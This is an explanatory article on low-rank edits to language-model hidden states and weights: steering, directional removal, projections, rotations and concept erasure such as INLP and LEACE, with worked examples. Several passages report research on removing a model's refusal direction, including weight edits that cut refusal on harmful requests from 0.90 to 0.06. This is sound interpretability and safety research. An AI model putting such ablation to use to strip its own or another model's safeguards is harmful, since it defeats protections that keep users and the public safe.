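# Low-dimensional and rank-one edits to neural network representations and how to test them

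## Hidden states, directions and matrix rank

A low-dimensional edit changes a neural network's internal computation along one direction, or a handful of them, out of thousands. Researchers make such edits mostly to language models, and they have two aims. One is to control the model, for example by making its answers more truthful or replacing one fact. The other is to explain the model, on the reasoning that if changing one direction changes the answer, that direction probably carries the relevant information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that an edit can change the output as intended and still mislead researchers about where the information is.

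### How a transformer builds up a hidden state

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. The width d ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token position has one vector of length d, called the hidden state or, in many papers, an activation.

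A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps in essentially this form:

h′ = h + attention(states at this position and earlier ones)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

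The hidden state after any layer is the token's initial vector plus every update so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes out this sum term by term. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream computes nothing itself; each layer reads from it through one matrix and writes back through another. Whatever a layer adds stays until a later layer cancels it.

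Information moves from one token to another through attention blocks, each of which contains several heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head assigns a weight aⱼ to that position and each earlier one, and writes the sum of aⱼ W_O W_V hⱼ into the stream. The matrix W_V compresses each hidden state, often to 64 or 128 numbers, and W_O expands the result back to d numbers.

The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of the hidden state h with an input vector k, applies a nonlinear function g, and adds g(k·h) u to the stream. A neuron therefore always writes along the same direction u, in varying amounts. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues count 100 times as many neurons as stream dimensions in the layers up to the halfway point of a 50-layer model. The stream's individual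 coordinates are not special, because rotating the whole space and every matrix to match would give the same model. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than single coordinates.

The model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. For example, if the final hidden state is (3, 1) and the vocabulary has two tokens, "Paris" with row (1, 0) and "Rome" with row (0, 1), the logits are 3 and 1 and the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Since the final hidden state is a sum of components and the multiplication is linear, each component's contribution to a logit can be calculated separately. One can also apply the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) does, to see which tokens already have the highest logits.

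The picture leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before it enters each block. Analysts usually treat the scale as a constant and fold it into the neighbouring matrices. Some recent models depart from the picture more seriously. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that carry several residual streams side by side and mix them at each layer, so "the hidden state at layer 20" no longer refers to a single vector of length d. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) replaces the fixed sum with a learned weighting of earlier layers' outputs. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to these designs, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out for the multi-stream case. Everything below assumes a single stream.

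### Directions, subspaces and rank

A direction is a vector of length one. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so (3, 4)·(1, 0) = 3×1 + 4×0 = 3. The dot product of a vector with a direction gives the vector's coordinate along that direction. A subspace contains all weighted sums of some set of directions. A single direction spans a line. In three dimensions, the vectors (a, b, 0) form a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace.

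The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, which makes them orthogonal. Papers on this subject often rely on cosines, but a value near zero is not evidence that two concepts are independent, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. At d = 4,096, the cosine of two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

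Cosines also depend on the units of each axis. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but stretching the first axis tenfold raises their cosine to 0.98. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this matters inside an attention head, where the dot products between two sets of small vectors (queries and keys) set the attention weights. Stretching the queries along one axis and shrinking the keys along it to compensate would change the cosines but not the function the model computes. This particular rescaling does not affect the residual stream, so cosines there stay the same.

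The outer product u kᵀ builds a matrix from two vectors. With u = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), the matrix has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). If the input is h = (1, 1), the dot product k·h is 4 and the output is 4u = (4, 8). The output is a multiple of u for every input. The usual shorthand is that the matrix reads along k and writes along u.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2) has rank one because all its outputs are multiples of (1, 2). Adding it to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives a matrix with rows (4, 1) and (6, 3), whose outputs fill the whole plane. The edit has rank one but the edited map has rank two, so the two ranks need separate names.

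The null space of a matrix holds the inputs it sends to zero. For u kᵀ above, (1, −3) is such an input, because 3 − 3 = 0. The row space holds the input directions that affect the output, here the line along k, and it is orthogonal to the null space. An MLP's output matrix maps 4d neuron values down to d numbers, so its null space takes up at least three quarters of the input dimensions. Makelov and colleagues use this to give a simple example of an edit that cannot work. Shifting the neuron values along a null-space direction leaves the MLP's output unchanged.

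Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces σ u vᵀ, ordered by size σ. The u's are mutually orthogonal directions, and so are the v's. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) splits into a piece of size 3 along (1, 1)/√2 and a piece of size 1 along (1, −1)/√2. Dropping the smaller piece leaves a matrix with both rows equal to (1.5, 1.5), which is the closest rank-one matrix to the original in summed squared error. SVD is useful because it shows the size of each piece, whereas rank counts every nonzero piece equally. A matrix with pieces of size 3 and 0.001 has rank two, though for most purposes it acts like a rank-one matrix.

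### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input, such as sentiment or language, as directions in the space of hidden states. This does not follow from the algebra above. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and others, with popularizing the phrase. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis by writing the hidden state as a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

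If that is right, small edits should work very well. Suppose "French" is (1, 0) and "positive" is (0, 1), so that a positive French sentence has the state (1, 1). Subtracting (0, 2) changes the state to (1, −1), which is negative and still French. It also helps that the readout is close to linear, so adding a vector to a hidden state shifts the logits by roughly that vector's image under the unembedding, as *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) explains. This covers only the direct route to the output; later layers also respond to the change, and they are not linear. According to the same paper, adding the difference between two groups' average states fails when the network represents a concept nonlinearly.

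*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the hypothesis the basis for steering vectors, but notes that real concept vectors are rarely perfectly orthogonal, unlike (1, 0) and (0, 1). If "positive" were (0.6, 0.8), pushing a state one unit along it would also move the state 0.6 units along "French".

The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features, and it looks false because some models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version covers only some features. Lee and colleagues reasonably object that nothing could refute the weak version, since any counterexample can be counted as a feature it doesn't cover. They want each claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset.

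Using vector arithmetic such as "king minus man plus woman", GloVe word vectors reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but under 30% on a larger one. In OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes (trained linear readouts) distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers used the probes to distinguish "my" stones from "yours" instead.

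### Editing states and editing weights

An edit to a hidden state happens while the model runs. Code changes the vector at a chosen layer and position, and the remaining layers run on the result. Turning off the code restores the original model. An edit to weights changes a stored matrix, so it applies to every later input until someone undoes it.

Steering and weight edits are algebraically similar. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write one linear step inside the model as Wh + b, where b is a fixed vector called the bias. Adding a steering vector v to the result gives Wh + b + v, which is the same as permanently changing the bias from b to b + v. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, leaves W frozen and adds a low-rank matrix BA to it, so the hidden state changes by BAh.

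A steering vector adds the same amount to every state it reaches, while the amount a rank-one update adds depends on the state. For example, the rank-one matrix u kᵀ from above adds 4u when h is (1, 1) and nothing when h is (1, −3). Both edits use far fewer numbers than ordinary fine-tuning. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, a steering vector has 4,096 numbers, a rank-one update has 8,192, and the full matrix has about 16.8 million.

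Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and direct weight changes in two openly available chat models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. All three kinds of edit produced similar curves. The models' tendency towards the target concept grew about linearly with strength and then levelled off, while their ability to give coherent, on-task answers was highest near zero strength and fell from there. A curve of behaviour against strength would therefore be a poor way to tell which kind of edit produced it.

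### What a successful edit can show

Suppose that adding a vector v at some middle layer turns a model's film reviews from negative to positive. This result supports the claim that v changes the sentiment of the output, but not the claims that the network itself uses v to represent sentiment or that sentiment is one-dimensional.

Overreach of this kind looks common. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods support. The figure is uncertain because it depends on how causally one reads verbs like "encodes".

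Even the claim about behaviour holds only on average, over the prompts and strengths tested. Within that scope it is well supported, and it may be enough for someone who only wants more cheerful reviews. Joshi and colleagues call such a vector a control handle.

If the network uses v, then without any editing its hidden states differ along v between positive and negative text, and later layers depend on that difference. A probe can test the first condition, but steering tests neither directly, because it shows how the network responds to a change that might never occur in normal operation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes sufficiency from necessity: if adding a direction produces the behaviour, this suggests that the direction is sufficient in that context, perhaps by a route that bypasses the normal computation, while if deleting it removes the behaviour, this suggests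 that it is necessary on those inputs.

Neither result rules out that other vectors would work equally well, or that v mixes sentiment with another property, such as formality. Joshi and colleagues would be more convinced by a vector that keeps working on new kinds of text and whose effects combine properly with those of other interventions on the model.

The researcher chooses the dimension of an edit, so a successful one-dimensional edit does not show that the concept is one-dimensional. If the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, pushing the state along the horizontal axis will succeed in changing the model's answer for many days. But the points (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have the same horizontal coordinate, so no reading along that axis can separate them. Joshi and colleagues note that probes trained on different datasets can for this reason find different directions for one concept,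 each a partial view of the same subspace. Yao and colleagues stress that a plane is as linear as a line, so the linear representation hypothesis does not imply that a concept has only one dimension. A ten-dimensional edit can also succeed when the concept does not need ten dimensions, because nine of them may lie in the null space of everything downstream.

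## The kinds of edit and how to tell them apart

Researchers who report a "rank-one" edit may have deleted one direction from the hidden state, kept only one direction, or added a fixed vector. The formulas distinguish these edits, and one small example is enough to follow all three.

Let the hidden state be h = (2, 1, 3) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The coordinate of h along v is v·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. So h is the sum of a part along v, 2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and an orthogonal remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 3).

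### Shifts and rank-one updates

A shift adds a fixed multiple of v, and is what people usually mean by steering:

h → h + αv

With α = 2 the result is (3.2, 2.6, 3). The shift adds the same vector, αv, to every input, so it is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). It is not linear, because it sends the zero vector to αv and a linear map always sends zero to zero.

A rank-one update adds a multiple of u that depends on the state:

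h → h + u(k·h) = (I + ukᵀ)h

With k = (0, 0, 1) and u = v, the dot product k·h is 3, so the update adds 3v and gives (3.8, 3.4, 3).

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) calls adding one fixed vector the "standard rank-1 form" of steering. The name makes some sense because the changes at different tokens all lie on one line. Appending a constant 1 to every hidden state also lets us write the shift as a rank-one matrix that reads only that extra coordinate. Without the extra coordinate, the shift changes only a constant term, not a matrix.

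The difference matters most for states that have no component along v. The update h + a·v(v·h) reads and writes along v, so it amplifies whatever component is already there. With a = 1 it sends h to (3.2, 2.6, 3), the same point as the shift, because v·h = 2. The remainder (0.8, −0.6, 3) has no component along v, so amplification leaves it unchanged, while the shift moves it to (2, 1, 3). Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, where amplification cannot induce a feature that is absent.

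*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* compares adding a fixed vector (a shift) with adding a vector that depends linearly on the state. The state-dependent edit did better when the task needed a more complex transformation, but it needed more data on easy tasks. The paper tested a toy classification problem and no language models, so it illustrates what shifts cannot do but doesn't show how often that matters in practice.

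### Removal, projection and the two ranks

Removal, which papers also call directional ablation or orthogonalisation, subtracts the part of h along v:

h → h − v(v·h) = (I − vvᵀ)h

This gives (0.8, −0.6, 3) and is the rank-one update with k = v and u = −v. Projection onto v instead keeps only the part along v, vvᵀh = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Projection onto an m-dimensional subspace is UUᵀh, where the columns of U are m mutually orthogonal unit vectors in that subspace.

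Both operations are orthogonal projections, which is probably why people mix them up, but they differ in rank. Removal subtracts vvᵀ from the identity, so the edit has rank one, while the edited map has rank d − 1 because it can still output any vector orthogonal to v. Projection onto m dimensions is a map of rank m, and the edit, UUᵀ − I, has rank d − m. At d = 4,096, removing one direction is an edit of rank 1 and a map of rank 4,095, and projecting onto one direction swaps these ranks. A network may well work normally after the removal, but the projection discards almost all the information about the token at that site. Anyone who fits a matrix to hidden states should therefore subtract the identity before testing whether the edit has low rank.

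If two directions overlap, removing the second can put back part of the first. For example, v and (1, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0.6. Removing v from h gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), and then removing (1, 0, 0) gives (0, −0.6, 3), whose coordinate along v is −0.48 rather than 0. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by stacking the directions as rows of a matrix V and removing their whole span at once, with the projection P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺V. The pseudoinverse (VVᵀ)⁺ corrects for the overlap. In the example, this method turns h into (0, 0, 3).

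Some rank-one updates are projections and others are not. A projection changes nothing the second time, so the test is to apply the map twice:

(I + ukᵀ)² = I + 2ukᵀ + u(k·u)kᵀ = I + (2 + k·u)ukᵀ

If u and k are nonzero, I + ukᵀ is a projection exactly when k·u = −1, because its square is I + (2 + k·u)ukᵀ. The projection is orthogonal if u is also a multiple of k, and oblique otherwise.

For an oblique example, take k = (1, 0.5, 0) and u = −v, so that k·u = −1. Then k·h = 2.5 and the result is h − 2.5v = (0.5, −1, 3). Applying the edit again changes nothing, because k·(0.5, −1, 3) = 0. The edit sets the coordinate along k to zero but leaves a coordinate of −0.5 along v. It moves h by 2.5 units, whereas removal moved it by 2. Least-squares methods for erasing a concept use projections of this kind.

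Whether the edit can be undone also depends on k·u. When k·u is −1, the map sends u to zero, so it has rank d − 1 and can't be inverted. For any other value, the map has rank d and is invertible. The earlier update with k = (0, 0, 1) and u = v has k·u = 0, so it is invertible. Applying it again adds another 3v and gives (5.6, 5.8, 3).

### Interchanges and rotations

An interchange along v takes one coordinate from a second run of the model. Call the state in the run under study the base state h_b, and the state from the other input the source state h_s:

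h_b → h_b + vvᵀ(h_s − h_b)

With h as the base and (1, 3, −1) as the source, the source's coordinate along v is 3 and the base's is 2, so the result is h + (3 − 2)v = (2.6, 1.8, 3). The source affects the result only through its coordinate along v. Makelov and colleagues write the edit using this difference in coordinates, while Ferrando and colleagues remove the base's projection onto v and add the source's, which gives the same result.

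*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives the general form, h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b), where the columns of P are orthogonal unit vectors. If the columns span the whole space, the result is h_s, and the edit is whole-state patching. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching single neurons also fits the formula, with coordinate axes as the columns.

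For a fixed source, an interchange removes v and then shifts the state along v by the source's coordinate. Removal alone is equivalent to an interchange with a source whose coordinate is zero, a value the network may never produce. If the coordinates along v range from 4 to 6 on ordinary text, removal moves every state outside that range. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that removal does not necessarily leave the state anywhere meaningful, and reports that it made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, output nonsense. Adding a fixed multiple of v after removal sets every state's coordinate to a chosen value, which can be one the network does produce.

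A rotation turns the part of the state that lies in one plane and leaves the rest alone. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, describe the plane by two orthogonal unit vectors b₁ and b₂ and write the matrix as

R = I − (b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ) + [b₁ b₂] R_φ [b₁ b₂]ᵀ

where R_φ is the ordinary two-by-two rotation by the angle φ. With b₁ = v and b₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0), the plane consists of the first two coordinates, and a quarter turn sends h to (−1, 2, 3). The map has rank d, since one can always turn back, and the edit has rank two.

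In their experiments, Vu and Nguyen mostly rotate each state to a target angle θ instead of by a fixed amount. The new in-plane part keeps the old part's length and points along cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂. This edit is no longer linear. With θ = 0, the in-plane part of h, (2, 1, 0), becomes 2.24v. So does the in-plane part of −h, which a linear map would send to −2.24v. Their adaptive version rotates only the states with a positive coordinate along the feature direction, and this condition also makes it nonlinear.

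### When a weight change does the same thing

Suppose that a matrix W computes the hidden state, h = Wx. Removing v from the output gives

(I − vvᵀ)Wx = Wx − v(vᵀW)x = (W − v(vᵀW))x

This holds for every x, so removing v from the output is the same as adding −v(vᵀW) to the weights. This change is an outer product, so it has rank one, or is zero if Wx never has a component along v. For example, let W have rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), and let x = (1, 1), so that Wx = (2, 1, 3). Then vᵀW = (1.2, 0.8), and the edited matrix has rows (1.28, −0.48), (−0.96, 0.36) and (1, 2). Multiplying it by x gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), as before. Glass and colleagues scale the change by a factor between 0 and 1 for partial removal, and reverse its sign for amplification.

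The proof assumes that W alone produces h, which isn't true in a transformer. If the layer also has a bias b, the weight change leaves b's component along v in place, so one has to remove that separately. The skip connection matters more, because the block adds Wx to the state produced by earlier layers. If that earlier state is (1, 1, 0), its coordinate along v is 1.4, and no change to W will affect it.

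The original proof, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), deals with this by assuming that v has already been removed from everything written earlier. To satisfy the assumption, one edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream, which Glass and colleagues list as the token embedding, the attention output matrices and the MLP output matrices. For an 80-layer model, the whole edit therefore consists of 161 rank-one changes if each attention and MLP block has a single output matrix.

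Later layers can also write v again, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes a direction estimated at layer 40 from the hidden state at all 80 layers. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 on one half of the test items, and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing the direction at every layer corresponds to editing all the matrices that write to the hidden state. No edit to layer 40's output matrices is equivalent to removing the direction at that layer alone, because the removal also deletes what layers 1 to 39 wrote.

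Normalisation can also break the equivalence. Vu and Nguyen note that some models, such as Gemma 2, normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream. The normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If the edited matrix outputs (0.8, −0.6, 3) and the gains are 2, 1 and 1, the block writes a multiple of (1.6, −0.6, 3), which has a component along v again. One would have to remove v after the normalisation or account for the gains in the weight change.

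Finally, a weight change acts at every token of every prompt, while an edit to hidden states can be limited to some tokens. No fixed change to W can therefore reproduce a hidden-state edit that stops partway through a response. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) applies hidden-state edits either over a prefix or throughout generation.

The bias can absorb a constant shift, which is where Xu and colleagues put it, though a model without bias terms needs one added. Glass and colleagues say that the weights cannot absorb a shift, but this is true only of the weight matrix. An edit that depends on its input can also be folded into the parameters if the edited state is an affine function of the original state h. For example, *WAQS* (2026) steers along the gradient of a quadratic probe. That gradient has the form Ah + c, so the edit can be folded into the weights and bias. Nonlinear edits, such as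 rotation to a target angle, cannot be folded in this way.

Full removal is easy to check in the weights, since vᵀW′ = 0 for the edited matrix W′. Glass and colleagues used the length of vᵀW to test whether ordinary fine-tuning undoes such edits. In five chat models, editing the weights to suppress refusal cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 0.90 to 0.06. Supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, in which about 0.1% of examples were refusals, raised it to 0.61. But across all their runs, fine-tuning reversed on average only 0.4% of the edit's change to vᵀW. The models seem to have recovered the behaviour in some other way, so vᵀW is poor evidence of how a model now behaves, even though it is good evidence of which edit someone made.

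### Choosing what to read, where to write and how strongly

Removing a direction v by editing the weights W fixes three choices at once. The edit writes along v, reads along Wᵀv, and is just strong enough to cancel W's existing output along v. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes each choice separately, for every attention head and every MLP neuron, and writes each change as ΔW = λukᵀ, where u and k are unit vectors.

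The writing direction follows from the requirement that the output change only along v. The output changes by λu(k·x), so u has to be v or −v. For the reading direction, they note that a component already contributes v·Wx = (Wᵀv)·x along v, and they want the edit to vary across inputs in step with this contribution. Setting k along Wᵀv makes the two exactly proportional, so no other choice can correlate better. (A single neuron's input is one number, which leaves only a sign to choose.)

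The strength depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0) / s

The threshold t leaves weakly aligned components unedited, and s penalizes large edits. For the matrix W above, Wᵀv = (1.2, 0.8), so k = (0.83, 0.55). If the average input is (1, 1), then g = 0.53, and with t = s = 0.2 the strength is 1.67. Removal has the same u and k, with λ = −‖Wᵀv‖ = −1.44. Like amplification, Steer2Edit therefore has no effect on inputs for which the component wrote nothing along v.

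Sun and colleagues report that, at matched performance on unrelated tasks, this method beat the best of three steering methods by 17.2% on refusing jailbreak prompts, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening models' long reasoning. The best edits for refusal and truthfulness changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning changed MLP neurons across many layers. Sun and colleagues take this difference as a sign of where each behaviour is located in the model. It is some evidence for that, but they tuned separate penalties for heads and neurons on each task, and those penalties also affect which components are edited.

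### How edits change length and angle

Most edits along v change the state's length as well as its angle to v:

| Edit | Result | Length | Angle to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3) | 3.74 | 58° |
| Removal | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 3.16 | 90° |
| Shift, α = 2 | (3.2, 2.6, 3) | 5.10 | 38° |
| Update, k = (0, 0, 1), u = v | (3.8, 3.4, 3) | 5.92 | 32° |
| Quarter turn in the plane of b₁ and b₂ | (−1, 2, 3) | 3.74 | 74° |

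The longer a hidden state is, the less a given shift turns it. Adding 2v turns h by 19 degrees but turns 10h, which points the same way, by only 2.5 degrees. Vu and Nguyen found that hidden states grow longer through the layers, so a shift strength that works at one layer may do very little at a later one.

They also argue that shifts and removals are both rotations once one rescales the result to the original length of h. A shift turns h towards or away from v by less than 180 degrees, and removal turns it to 90 degrees from v. The algebra is correct for any single state, but the plane of rotation contains h, so the plane and angle differ between states and no single rotation matrix reproduces a shift.

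Their experiments agree with the algebra. When they rotated states in this moving plane and tuned both methods, rotation and shifting got identical scores in all six models on HarmBench, a test of harmful compliance. They still prefer a fixed plane, spanned by the feature direction and the main axis along which its estimates vary between layers. They swept the target angle around the full circle in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model. Perplexity never exceeded 2.7 in the fixed plane but reached 33.5 in the moving one. This is not very surprising, because the moving plane contains h, so half a turn sends the whole state to −h, while half a turn in the fixed plane leaves most of the state unchanged.

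Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether a state's length matters by training probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given only the state's direction did about as well as probes given the full state, while probes given only its length stayed near chance. So the information about these concepts is mostly in the direction.

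They then compared ways of reaching the same angle. If the target cosine with v is 0.8, a shift with α = 2.22 gets h there, leaving the remainder (0.8, −0.6, 3) unchanged but lengthening the state. Spherical steering keeps the length at 3.74, so it has to shrink the remainder by 29%, and the third coordinate falls from 3 to 2.13. At large angles, the length-preserving version harmed perplexity and general knowledge scores much more. With the target cosine fixed at 0.7, multiplying the state's length by 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the task scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

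Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a state of fixed length has limited room for other information. Another explanation is possible in models that normalise before each block. The next block receives the same input whatever the state's length, so length only determines how large the steered state is relative to what later layers add to it. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They also test steering at one layer per model and no factor above 1.2, so the best value may be higher. The results are still a good reason to report angle and length separately. Some methods set both directly. COAST, one of the operators in *One Token Can Be Enough*, fixes the state's length and its cosine with v, then picks the vector that disturbs other features least.

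### Checks that identify an edit

Someone who has an unknown edit, as code or as a fitted matrix, can usually identify it by applying it to the zero vector, to several ordinary states, and then to its own outputs. One state is never enough because, as shown earlier, shifting and amplifying can give the same result on a single state. Even many states may not be enough unless they vary along every direction that the edit might read. For example, if every state in the sample has a third coordinate of 3, the update with k = (0, 0, 1) adds 3v each time and looks like a shift.

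The table gives the rank of the linear part of each map, excluding added constants. The ranks assume that the interchange has a fixed source, that u and k are nonzero, and that the rotation is not a full turn.

| Edit | Formula | Result for h = (2, 1, 3) | Rank of map | Rank of edit | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | h + αv | (3.2, 2.6, 3) | d | 0 | The change is the same for every state, including zero |
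| Rank-one update | h + u(k·h) | (3.8, 3.4, 3) | d, or d − 1 if k·u = −1 | 1 | Every change is a multiple of u and doubles when h doubles |
| Removal | (I − vvᵀ)h | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | d − 1 | 1 | The output has no component along v, and a second application changes nothing |
| Oblique projection | (I + ukᵀ)h, with k·u = −1 and u not a multiple of k | (0.5, −1, 3) | d − 1 | 1 | A second application changes nothing, but the matrix is not symmetric |
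| Projection onto m dimensions | UUᵀh | (1.2, 1.6, 0) for U = v | m | d − m | Every output lies in the subspace, and states already there do not change |
| Interchange | h_b + vvᵀ(h_s − h_b) | (2.6, 1.8, 3) for the source (1, 3, −1) | d − 1 | 1 | The output has the source's coordinate along v and matches the base elsewhere |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Rh | (−1, 2, 3) for a quarter turn | d | 2 | Every state keeps its length, and −h goes to minus the result for h |
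| Rotation to a target angle | In-plane part set to angle θ | (1.34, 1.79, 3) for θ = 0 | Not linear | Not linear | Every state keeps its length, but h and −h get the same in-plane part |

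## Projections that remove a concept

Removing a direction gives every hidden state the same coordinate along it, but other directions may also carry information about a concept such as gender. The stricter goal of linear erasure is that no linear classifier trained on the edited states should predict the concept better than a constant guess based only on how common each class is. Some researchers want this for fairness, for example to stop a hiring model from using gender, and others want to see how a model behaves without a concept.

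### Iterative null-space projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method, iterative null-space projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept and removes its weight direction w from every state, so that the classifier gives every state the same score. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier succeeds. For a two-class concept, each round removes one dimension. Each new w is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so the rounds together amount to one orthogonal projection.

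"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased of 150,000 common words. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds of projection. A small neural network trained on the edited vectors still told them apart with 85.0% accuracy.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) used a single projection that removed the difference between the two classes' average vectors. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as Ravfogel and colleagues' repeated rounds of projection, and it disturbed words' nearest neighbours less. The number of rounds is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions.

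### Why the class averages matter

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed why one projection can be enough by proving that a concept is linearly erased exactly when every class has the same average state.

A linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score at the class's average representation. For a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss on a class is at least the loss at that average score. If all the class averages coincide, the classifier gives each class the same average score, so its loss can be no lower than that of a constant guess. If the averages differ, some linear classifier has lower cross-entropy than any constant guess.

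The theorem covers only convex losses, so it doesn't apply to accuracy. Suppose one class has states −1, −1 and 2 on a line and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression gives every state the same prediction, yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues defined erasure by accuracy, so their definition differs slightly from the theorem's.

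Let X be the hidden state and Z the class label, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The covariance between coordinate i of the state and class j is

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

The class averages are therefore equal exactly when the matrix of these covariances, Σ_XZ, is zero. An affine edit PX + b changes the matrix to PΣ_XZ, since the constant b has no effect on covariance. The condition for linear erasure is

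PΣ_XZ = 0

With two classes, every column of Σ_XZ is a multiple of δ, the difference between the two class averages, so the condition reduces to Pδ = 0. INLP usually doesn't meet this condition at first. Removing a classifier's direction w turns δ into δ − w(w·δ), which is zero only if w is parallel to δ. A trained classifier's w also depends on the spread of the data, so it generally isn't parallel to δ, and part of the difference remains.

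### Deriving the smallest edit

The condition Pδ = 0 says what P must send to zero, which constrains its null space, but leaves its range free. For two classes, every map of the form

P = I − δkᵀ, with k·δ = 1

satisfies it. This is a rank-one edit that writes along δ and reads along k. The outputs are the vectors with no component along k, so choosing k means choosing the range.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the range that moves the data least. If the states have average zero and covariance matrix Σ, the average squared distance moved is

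E‖PX − X‖² = ‖δ‖² kᵀΣk

Minimising this subject to k·δ = 1 gives

k = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The edit measures each representation along a direction in which the classes differ a lot relative to the data's overall spread. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear map does better, even if its edit has higher rank.

Their derivation uses whitening, a change of coordinates W = Σ^(−1/2) that gives the data variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. In whitened coordinates, the smallest edit is an ordinary orthogonal projection. LEACE therefore whitens the centred state, finds the part in the span of WΣ_XZ, converts that part back and subtracts it:

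x → x − W⁺ΠW(x − E[X])

Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. With two classes, this formula reduces to the one with k above. With c classes, the edit has rank at most c − 1.

The resulting projection is usually oblique. With two classes, it is orthogonal only if k is parallel to δ, which happens only when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, so that Σ scales δ without turning it.

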